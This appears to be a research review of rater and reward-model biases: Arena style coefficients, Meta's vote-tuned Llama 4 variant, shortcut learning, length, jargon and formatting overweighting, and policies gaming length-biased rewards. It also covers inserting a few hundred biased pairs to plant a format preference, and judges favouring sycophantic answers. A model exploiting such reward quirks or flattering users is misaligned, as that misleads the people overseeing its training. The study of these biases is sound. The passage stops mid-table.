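Voters also favoured answers with a strongly positive or negative tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and very negative answers beat them in 54%. Arena suggests that some users had asked for negative answers, with prompts such as "Roast me". The coefficient for emoji was close to zero.

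### Why a style coefficient does not prove bias

A positive coefficient for length means that longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, but it doesn't explain why. The regression gives each model a single strength, so it can't account for differences in quality among that model's answers. If a model shows its working on only some mathematics problems, for example, the answers with working are longer and more often correct. They win more votes, and the regression attributes those wins to length. LMSYS gives much the same example and calls the analysis observational.

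These estimates depend on which other variables are in the regression. The list coefficient is 0.111 when length is left out and 0.031 when it is included, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. The regression has no good measure of correctness, and adding one might reduce the length coefficient in the same way.

Correcting for style can be unfair to a model whose answers are long because they are thorough. The adjusted ranking shows how models would compare if style did not influence votes, which is fairer only if style deserves no weight.

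### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, including Maverick. It advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that it had not released to the public. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the announcement.

LMArena, which then ran the leaderboard, responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its policies. The Decoder (2025) reported that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

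The public version did much worse, ranking 32nd according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. That version also dropped in the rankings when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment.

The episode shows that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for what voters prefer. It's less clear how much of the gain came from style, since the two versions may have differed in other ways. The emoticons attracted attention, but the near-zero emoji coefficient suggests that they won few votes by themselves. The votes also don't show whether style misled people or they simply enjoyed the answers more.

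### What raters look at

If salience biases raters, it should do so by directing their attention. Several studies have recorded where people look while they judge AI outputs, but none has directly tested this explanation.

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose one picture from each of 60 AI-generated pairs. The average choice took 11 seconds. People looked at the picture they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13. Their gaze shifted towards the chosen picture in the last second before the choice. Where they looked last predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, but where they looked first did not predict it.

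This is evidence against the simplest account, that people choose the more conspicuous picture because they look at it first. The late shift in gaze could also follow the decision, as Zylberberg and colleagues argue it does when people choose between snacks. But the researchers did not vary how conspicuous the pictures were or analyse which parts people looked at, so a bright sky or an attractive face could still have influenced the choice.

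For text, the evidence doesn't suggest that people prefer whatever they look at most closely. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers, one answer after the other. They spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers, perhaps because weaker answers are harder to follow. The preferred answers were much longer overall. However, the labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from an existing dataset, so the analysis compares one group's reading with another group's choices.

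*Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, added reading-time features to reward models and improved their accuracy. A separate model predicted those features from the text, so the result doesn't show where raters looked.

Raters often don't read answers to the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. The 300 participants judged 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people for each pair. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answers they rejected and 16 in those they chose.

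Skipping the end of an answer could contribute to length bias, because a rater can see that an answer is long without checking what the last paragraphs add. Skipping could also be an efficient way to reject a clearly worse answer. The researchers found no sign that people who read less of the text disagreed with each other more.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse tracking in a more natural setting, where people chatted with language models about topics they had picked. The participants' attention also fell mostly on the early part of each answer. Reward models given only the text predicted people's choices with about 55% accuracy, and a model that also used gaze and mouse movements reached 64%. If these users had strongly and consistently favoured longer answers, the text-only models should have done better than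 55%.

A direct test would resemble the snack experiments. Researchers would randomly choose one output to make longer or brighter, track raters' eyes, and control how long they could look at each output. Without these controls, researchers can use gaze data to show that attention and choice are correlated, but not that a conspicuous feature caused either.

### Time, knowledge and instructions

The psychology experiments suggest that people rely more on conspicuous features when they hurry, and many raters work quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look up facts.

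Giving raters more time is less certain to help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking claims barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099). De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed. But people spend longer on difficult cases, which could hide any benefit of extra time. To find out, researchers would have to assign time limits at random.

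Knowledge is also hard to separate from effort. Hosking and colleagues caught far more errors than their crowdworkers did, but that may be because they checked more carefully. Participants in Steyvers's multiple-choice experiments knew little about the questions. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People with so little knowledge must judge an answer mostly by how its explanation reads.

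Instructions seem to change what raters pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from people who had first checked for specific errors and from people who had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error. This may be partly because people who have just marked an error feel obliged to lower the score to be consistent.

### How often raters agree

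Raters often disagree about which output is better. De Langis and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When raters choose between two answers, this means that two raters agree on about 62% of pairs. Agreement on images is similar. The paper introducing SRPO, a method for training image generators, cites agreement of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.

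If raters choose independently and every pair is equally difficult, 62% agreement means that about three in four raters choose the more popular answer, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 1.1. Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 is less than a quarter of this, so it would rarely overturn a clear preference. But pairs differ in difficulty, and when two answers are almost equally good, a small preference for length can decide the choice.

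Raters can reasonably want different things, so low agreement between them is not itself evidence of bias. But it affects which preferences remain when a dataset combines many raters. If half of them prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, those preferences largely cancel out, while a slight preference for length that most of them share remains in the data.

### Perhaps raters simply like these features

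Raters may choose long, warm or neatly formatted answers because they enjoy them or find them useful. A reward model is supposed to predict preferences, so if that is why raters choose these answers, favouring them is not an error. This argument is persuasive for Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts and know best what they wanted. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that people often liked answers with lists. The argument is even stronger for pictures, because vivid colour can be part of what makes a picture good.

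Enjoyment doesn't explain the mistakes about facts, because a person can enjoy an assertive style and still notice that the answer is false. Hosking's crowdworkers had to find errors, and they missed more when the text was assertive. Steyvers's participants had to estimate the chance that an answer was right, and longer explanations raised their estimates without making them better at spotting wrong answers.

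Many real choices fall between these cases. Someone who votes for a confident answer may like its tone, but may also wrongly believe it is correct. One way to tell would be to point out the factual errors and ask the person to choose again. If they switch, the tone had probably misled them, whereas keeping their choice suggests they probably value the tone for its own sake. Preference datasets usually record only the first choice.

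## How training can give a feature more weight than raters gave it

A reward model can overweight length even if its raters gave length no weight. Raters judge an answer by reading it, but the reward model may process the text imperfectly. If longer answers tend to be better, length helps the model estimate quality, so training gives length a weight of its own.

### Length as a clue to quality

A small linear example shows how this happens. Suppose each answer has a quality q and a feature φ, here length, both with mean 0 and variance 1 and with correlation ρ. Raters score answers by q alone. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measurement of quality, m = q + e, where the error e has variance v and is unrelated to q and φ.

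Training looks for the weights a and b that bring a·m + b·φ as close as possible to q, in average squared error. At the best weights, the remaining error is uncorrelated with both m and φ, which gives two equations:

a(1 + v) + bρ = 1 and aρ + b = ρ.

Their solution is

a = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + v − ρ²) and b = vρ/(1 + v − ρ²).

If ρ = 0.4 and v = 1, the reward model gives measured quality a weight of 0.46 and length a weight of 0.22. Padding an answer to make it one standard deviation longer, without making it better, leaves the raters' score unchanged but raises the reward model's score by 0.22. Improving the answer by one standard deviation at the same length would raise the reward model's score by 0.46 on average, so about two standard deviations of padding raise it as much as one of quality.

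The weight on length depends on how badly the model measures quality. With ρ still at 0.4:

| Error variance v | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

When quality is measured perfectly, length gets no weight. As the measurement of quality gets worse, the weight on length approaches 0.4, the best weight for predicting quality from length alone. If longer answers tended to be worse, ρ would be negative, and the reward model would penalize length even though the raters ignored it.

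Training is working properly when it adds this extra weight, because a model that uses length can predict 54% of the variation in quality when v = 1, compared with 50% for one that ignores it. Developers usually test reward models on held-out pairs from the same source, where the model that overweights length would beat the one that ignores it.

### From scores to choices

Real preference data consist of choices between two outputs, and training fits the Bradley-Terry formula instead of minimizing squared error. The same calculation applies if q, m and φ stand for differences between the two outputs. If these differences follow a normal distribution, both weights shrink by the same proportion. This happens because the model has incomplete information about which output is better, so its best predictions are closer to 50% than the raters' true probabilities. For example, if raters choose A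 with probability σ(q), the weights fall by about 8%, to 0.42 and 0.20.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO, whose loss has the same logistic form. When score differences are small, the best weights solve linear equations like the ones above. According to the paper, a feature that doesn't affect quality can gain weight either because preferred outputs contain more of it on average or because it correlates with features that do affect quality.

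They prove that such a feature generally gets some weight. But if raters judge by quality alone and the model measures quality exactly, the two effects cancel in these equations and the feature gets none. Adding measurement error restores the ratio in the example above. Correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough by itself to cause overweighting.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the extra weight, because that weight is already the best one for the data. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small neural network that scored artificial outputs. When they then reversed the correlation between quality and the irrelevant features, the network picked the better output only about 25% of the time. According to their post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, accuracy stayed at that level when they increased the training set from 2,000 pairs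 to 128,000.

They also trained a small language model to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and lobby size only correlated with quality. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The correlation in training was 0.99, much stronger than any plausible link between an answer's length and its quality, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in practice.

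### Is the reward model only copying its raters?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes systematic bias in the reward to bias in people's choices, in an analysis that sets aside limits on data and model capacity. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example. If a temporary state of the raters raises their preference for one answer from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the choices exactly raises that answer's relative score by 0.12.

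The linear example can include both effects if raters judge by q + wφ, giving length a weight of w. The best predictor then gives length a weight of w + b, where w comes from the raters and b from the model's imperfect measurement of quality. If the model had unlimited capacity and the text contained everything needed to judge its quality, b would be zero and the model would give length the same weight as the raters do. Better raters would reduce w, but reducing b requires a model that judges quality more accurately.

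### Features that are easy to learn

The reward model in the linear example makes the best possible use of its information. A neural network can give a feature even more weight than that model does. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the task is about. For example, it might recognize a bird by the lake behind it.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish between a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two separately, they generated data with two hidden features, a core feature that was 90% predictive and a shortcut feature that was at most equally predictive. They spread both features across an input of 100 numbers and made the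 shortcut more available by increasing the size of its signal.

They measured shortcut bias by comparing how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would. Linear networks had little bias. Adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to create a bias, and deeper networks had more. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks relied on the shortcut more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive.

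Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified, very wide network mathematically. In this approximation, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of signal size and class separation. Class separation is the distance, in standard deviations, from each class's average to the midpoint between the two averages. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a separation of 0.52. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's signal is more than about 2.4 times as large as the other's.

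The effect also appeared in images. When shown a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped them classify birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately.

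Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the correct label. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. At a match rate of 10%, which is chance, networks later followed the texture in 7% of pictures where texture and object conflicted. That share rose to 75% when the match rate was 75%.

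Early training on unreliable textures gave little lasting protection. After one more pass through data in which the texture was highly predictive, the networks that had started at 10% followed the texture in 83% of the conflicting pictures. This could matter for reward models, because developers make them by further training an existing language model on preference pairs. A language model that doesn't rely on length could learn to rely on it during that training.

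None of these experiments used a reward model, but length is probably highly available to one. The scoring head reads the last token, and language models track token positions. Bold text and lists are also easy to detect because they have their own formatting symbols. Checking whether an argument is sound takes much more computation, and a smaller model may be unable to do it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that small changes, such as adding a line that calls an answer helpful and safe, could flip a model's preference. It attributes some of these reversals to features that are predictive but unreliable.

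### Where the likeness to human salience ends

People and reward models both tend to use an easy clue when the content is hard to judge. The linear example applies equally to a person who knows little about a subject. If longer messages usually contain better arguments, that person is right to give length some weight, as the uninformed students in the persuasion experiments did.

A person can often reduce salience bias by slowing down, looking something up or deciding to ignore length, but a reward model with a scoring head does the same computation for every answer of a given length, and its weights don't change after training. A feature's availability depends on the network and its training data rather than on how much the feature stands out from its surroundings, so a feature the network has learned to use keeps its influence even when it is common.

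A model can also rely on different features than people do. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks classified pictures by individual pixels that happened to indicate the label. A person would be unlikely to notice such a pixel. A reward model could therefore overweight a feature that no rater noticed, and testing only the features that people find salient would miss it.

### Lists, bold text and emoji

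*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares the formatting preferences of people, GPT-4 and reward models. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. For lists, the figures were 38.8% and 31.7%. Preferred answers were also longer and more often had exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's choices on another benchmark showed a much larger gap for bold text, 42.8% against 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also favours emoji and links, while people do not.

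These figures are correlations, and better chatbots may use more formatting. To test the models more directly, the researchers removed a format from answers that contained it and recorded how often each model preferred the formatted version. They used 200 pairs per format and counted ties as half a win.

The table shows results for four of the models. FsfairX is a reward model with a scoring head, ArmoRM scores several qualities separately, and Skywork-Critic and GPT-4 Turbo are generative judges. The second column shows the share of answers with each format that were preferred in FsfairX's training data, calculated from the paper's counts.

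| Format | Preferred in FsfairX's training data | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Skywork-Critic | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 58% | 95.5% | 98% | 99.3% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 58% | 68.5% | 50.5% | 88.8% | 75.8% |
| Links | 53% | 64.5% | 27% | 75% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 52% | 59.5% | 28.5% | 85% | 88.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 49% | 28.5% | 34.5% | 77.8% | 80.5% |
| Emoji | 45% | 15% | 55% | 97.3% | 86.8% |

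FsfairX leans the same way as its training data on all six formats, including against emoji, which suggests that it learned the direction of each preference from the data. Its skew rates are much further from 50% than those in the data, but skew rates don't measure the size of a preference, so this doesn't prove that the model exaggerates the preferences it learned.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased rate because the two versions have the same content. That standard is too strict for lists, which can make an answer easier to follow, but more reasonable for exclamation marks. They didn't ask people to judge the edited pairs, so the experiment can't show how far the models depart from human preferences.

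### Installing a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference for a format. They removed every pair containing the format from a preference dataset, added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always won, and trained a reward model on the mixture. These are the shares of test pairs in which the model preferred the formatted version:

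| Biased pairs added | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted ones, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. A few hundred consistent examples were enough to give the model a strong preference.

The added pairs were less than 1% of the data but contained all the direct evidence about the format. The two versions in each pair differed only in format, so the model could only lower its loss on those pairs by rewarding the format. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers often lose. A few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect if the unformatted answer won in thousands of others. The result is most relevant to rare features, for which a small group of raters or a single data source may supply most of the examples.

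Removing a format from the data didn't guarantee a neutral model either. The model with no added pairs still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, though with 200 test pairs this is just outside the range expected by chance. The preference could have come from the language model the researchers started with.

### Five features, with people judging the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues did collect human judgements of the edited pairs, so their results are more informative about overweighting. They tested length, jargon, lists (which they call structure), sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

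The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, following the RATE method. Three people then judged each pair.

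The table shows the skew rate for reward models and for the human majority, and the share of pairs on which the two disagreed, which the paper calls miscalibration. The last column, calculated from the paper's agreement figures, is the share of individual human votes that differed from the majority.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Models against majority | Single votes against majority |
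|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | – | 28% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 14% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 23% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below the human rate | about 50% | about 41% | 26% |

The clearest signs of overweighting are for length, vagueness and jargon. The reward models usually scored the longer answer higher, although people usually preferred the shorter one. People chose the jargon-heavy version in only about a fifth of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in slightly less than half. Comparing the models with a 50% standard instead of with people would miss this overweighting of jargon.

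The reward models' preferences on structure stayed close to people's. The models disagreed with the majority less often than individual raters did, even though each rater's own vote counted towards that majority. This is evidence against the idea that reward models exaggerate every conspicuous feature.

The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but not always on the same questions, so the two disagreed about 41% of the time. This shows that the models predict individual choices poorly, but not that they give agreement with the user too much weight overall. The language-model judges, by contrast, chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

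Averaged over the five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Individual human votes differed from the majority about 22% of the time, so 22% is a fairer baseline than zero.

### Opposite signs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the amount of each feature correlated with the choices people and reward models made on these pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On average, then, people slightly disliked the features, while the model tended to choose the option with more of them. A model that only exaggerated these people's preferences would have had a more negative correlation than people did. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, not their signs.

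The training data partly explain this. All four reward models were trained on the same set of preference pairs, and the researchers examined 2,500 of them. When only one answer in a pair had a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. These rates correspond to score differences of 0.64 and 0.18 in Bradley-Terry units.

Preferences about structure match across the training data, the reward models and the people in the experiment. Jargon is slightly preferred in the training data, but the people in the experiment were clearly against it. In ordinary answers, technical terms may often come with expert content, so jargon could be a useful clue to quality in the training data. In the edited pairs, jargon came with little extra content, and people found it unhelpful. A reward model that had learned this clue would still give jargon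 credit, as the linear example predicts.

Other explanations are possible. The people who labelled the training data were not the ones who judged the edited pairs, and they may have liked jargon more. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more salient to the people in the experiment, which could have strengthened their dislike of it. To find out whether the reward models gave a feature more weight than the original raters did, researchers would need to have those raters judge the edited pairs and then compare their choices with the size of the models' score differences.

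Length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlation with human choices in the training sample as in the edited pairs. A difference in taste between the two groups is therefore less likely to explain why the models preferred long and vague answers. This is the study's best evidence that training itself added weight, though it relies on simple correlations in a small sample.

Training on preferences doesn't always increase the weight of surface features. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a reward model, the later of which had also been trained on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. It estimated how much each of several features added to the score, holding the others constant. Eloquence's contribution fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, while that of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The new pairs apparently gave the model a better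 way to predict choices than eloquence. These estimates are observational and depend on a language model's labels for each feature.

### Small samples and machine-made rewrites

With 100 pairs per feature, a skew rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The gaps of roughly 26 points for length and jargon are unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment could easily miss a difference of 5 or 10 points. Testing four reward models provides less information than four independent samples would, because all four scored the same pairs and were trained on the same data.

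The human majority is also uncertain. Raters could call a tie, and the researchers dropped pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. Only about one in six of the remaining length pairs had a unanimous vote, so three different raters would often have reached a different majority. Vagueness had the most agreement, with unanimous votes on more than half the pairs, but its three raters were the researchers themselves. They had the technical knowledge to judge the answers but also knew what the experiment was testing.

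Rewriting twice helps remove accidental differences between the versions, but not differences that the instructions ask for. The researchers told GPT-4o to write the jargon version for a technically proficient audience and the plain version in language that non-experts could understand. A rater who preferred the plain version may have been reacting to the intended audience as well as the vocabulary.

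The vagueness pairs have a similar problem. GPT-4o had to cover many aspects briefly in one version and explain a single aspect in depth in the other, so the answers differed in breadth as well as precision. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the vague answer is a series of short labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. Some of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may therefore have been a preference for lists.

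## Length and confident tone in text reward models

Early reward models tended to score longer answers higher, and language models trained against them wrote longer answers. On mathematics problems, several recent reward models instead penalize correct answers for being long. Expressed doubt has a more consistent effect than length. Most of the reward models tested so far score an answer lower when it opens by admitting uncertainty, even if the answer is right.

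### How much of the early gains came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They trained language models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against reward models built from three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

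The researchers grouped outputs from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared average scores within each bin. A gain within a bin can't be due to length, because the outputs in it are about equally long. The rest of the gain came from the shift towards longer outputs. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from gains within bins.

| Dataset | Tokens before and after training | Share of gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
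|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT outputs before training were as long as those after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the outputs shorter, the share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its outputs were already close to the length limit before training.

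The last two columns show how often simulated judges preferred the trained model's output to the original model's. For the length-only results, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

score = 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length.

For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an output of that length scored 1 and a 100-token output scored 0.64. Training on this formula produced almost the same win rates as training on the learned reward. The simulated judges were language models, which may favour length, so the result doesn't show that people would have liked the longer answers equally well.

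Length alone doesn't explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight WebGPT outputs from the original model and kept the longest, those outputs averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens but won 56%. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptive text to reach the target length.

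The reward models' scores correlated with answer length, at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were not preferred more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. So most of what it had learned from that dataset was length or something closely tied to it.

A reward model can look fairly accurate while relying on length. In the data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a model could reach that accuracy by always picking the longer answer, without understanding the text.

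### Is it length or information?

The main defence of these models is that longer answers usually say more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judgements mainly through the information an answer contains. They divide the quality of an answer, as a judge sees it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

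Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer but adds no information.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in different styles and then compare each answer with its ordinary one. When they pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, GPT-4 preferred the single copy more often. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost most comparisons. But when the researchers asked for thorough coverage of the relevant points, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones.

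Hu and colleagues then wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70% on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-3.5's win rate against the same GPT-4 answers rose from 15% to 30%.

These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't reward word count regardless of content, but weaker evidence that length has no effect of its own. Three identical copies are an obvious defect, so a judge that rejects them might still give some credit for subtle padding. Information mass also rose with word count in GPT-4's answers, so the detailed answers were both longer and more informative. The judge was also a general chat model, and a reward model trained on preference pairs may behave differently.

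Even if a judge prefers longer answers because they contain more information, it can give that information too much weight. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose a shorter answer.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically with models that judge answers to questions about pictures. One question was about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the picture didn't show the name, but the judge preferred an answer that gave a specific, false one. When asked the question directly, the judge correctly answered that the name could not be determined.

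Zou and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. For GPT-4o, the gap was 59 percentage points on one benchmark, and still 44.6 points after the researchers made the answers equally long. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, and because the measure counts the human choices as correct. But a gap this large at equal length suggests that the judge often gives extra detail too much credit.

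Hu and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to treat every preference for longer answers as a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also accepts that reward correlates with length partly because longer answers can be more informative. To test whether a reward model overweights length, researchers need tasks where extra words can't make an answer more correct.

### Recent models that penalize length

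Arithmetic problems are such a task, because a correct solution stays correct when someone explains each step at greater length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then wrote a more verbose version of the correct solution. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477.

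The researchers tested five reward models. The oldest, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, builds on the language model DeBERTa. The other four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, and their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in percentage points |
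|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two were about equally long, so its 83.7% result reflects a preference for length. The other four models recognized most of the concise correct solutions but were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B's error rate rose from 19% when the correct solution was concise to 44% when it was verbose.

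A reward model that ranks a concise correct solution above a verbose one is not necessarily wrong. A reader would probably prefer 171 words to 477 for a simple sum, and people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually preferred the shorter answer. Fein and colleagues object only when verbosity leads a model to prefer an incorrect solution.

The rewrites are a possible weakness. A small model may introduce mistakes when it expands a solution, and Fein and colleagues describe checking only the original solutions. They also rewrote the solutions only once, so the verbose versions may differ from the concise ones in ways other than length. Errors in the rewrites could explain some of the lower accuracy in the four newer models, but not DeBERTa's large gain on the same texts.

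The penalty also seems to apply mainly to heavy padding. In another test, a small language model wrote 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. Among solutions to the same problem, the correlation between score and length was 0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models. Ordinary variation in length barely affected the newer models' scores, at least on average.

On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of question, the newer models' scores rose with answer length. The correlation was 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, although this model penalised verbose mathematics the most. The benchmark's longer answers may be better, or the model may treat length differently outside mathematics. A researcher who looked only at this correlation would conclude that the model favours long answers and miss the penalty.

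### Why the reversal matters

Adding 300 words raised the score from DeBERTa but lowered the scores from the four newer models. A general preference for conspicuous features would have raised the score in every model, because the extra words are equally conspicuous in each case. In the snack experiments, by contrast, extra brightness consistently made people more likely to choose an item.

The results better fit the narrower claim that a reward model tends to give some weight to features that are easy to detect. The training data determine whether that weight is positive or negative. If developers select many pairs in which a long answer loses, a reward model could learn that length is a sign of a bad answer.

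Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to efforts to remove length bias, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the five models differ in size, architecture and training data. The three Skywork models share a training procedure, yet their losses ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points, so the underlying language model matters too. Separating the causes would require training the same model on data with and without the correction.

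Because of this reversal, an average across models can hide large effects. Verbosity lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on average across the five models, but one model gained 34 points and another lost 25. The results also can't be extended to all recent models, because the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to favour the longer answer on ordinary chat questions.

### Generative judges

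Generative judges also differ in how they treat length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
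| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
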